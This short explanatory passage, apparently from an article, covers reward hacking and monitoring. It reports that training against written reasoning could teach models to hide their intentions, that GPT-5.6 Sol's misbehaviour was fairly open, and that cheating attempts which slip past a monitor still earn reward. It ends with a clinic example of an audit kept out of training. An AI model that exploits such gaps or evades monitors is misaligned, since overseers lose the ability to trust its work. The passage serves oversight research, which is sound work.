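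OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning because this could teach them to hide their intentions. METR considers it a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI detected it. METR says it might become more worried if future models show far fewer such faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

Keeping refusals out of training doesn't remove the reward for using a gap, since an attempt that gets past the monitor and completes the task still scores well. Somebody has to examine successful attempts too and withhold the reward from those that broke the rules. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders, programs that score a model's work, to judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. This should reduce the reward for cheating, but only where the graders detect it.

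A check that never affects training avoids that problem. The clinic could have a receptionist compare 20 of the scheduler's moves each week with what the patients had asked for, without sharing the results with the supplier. If the scheduler's scores improved while this check found more bad moves, the clinic would have reason to suspect that the scheduler had learned to exploit a gap.
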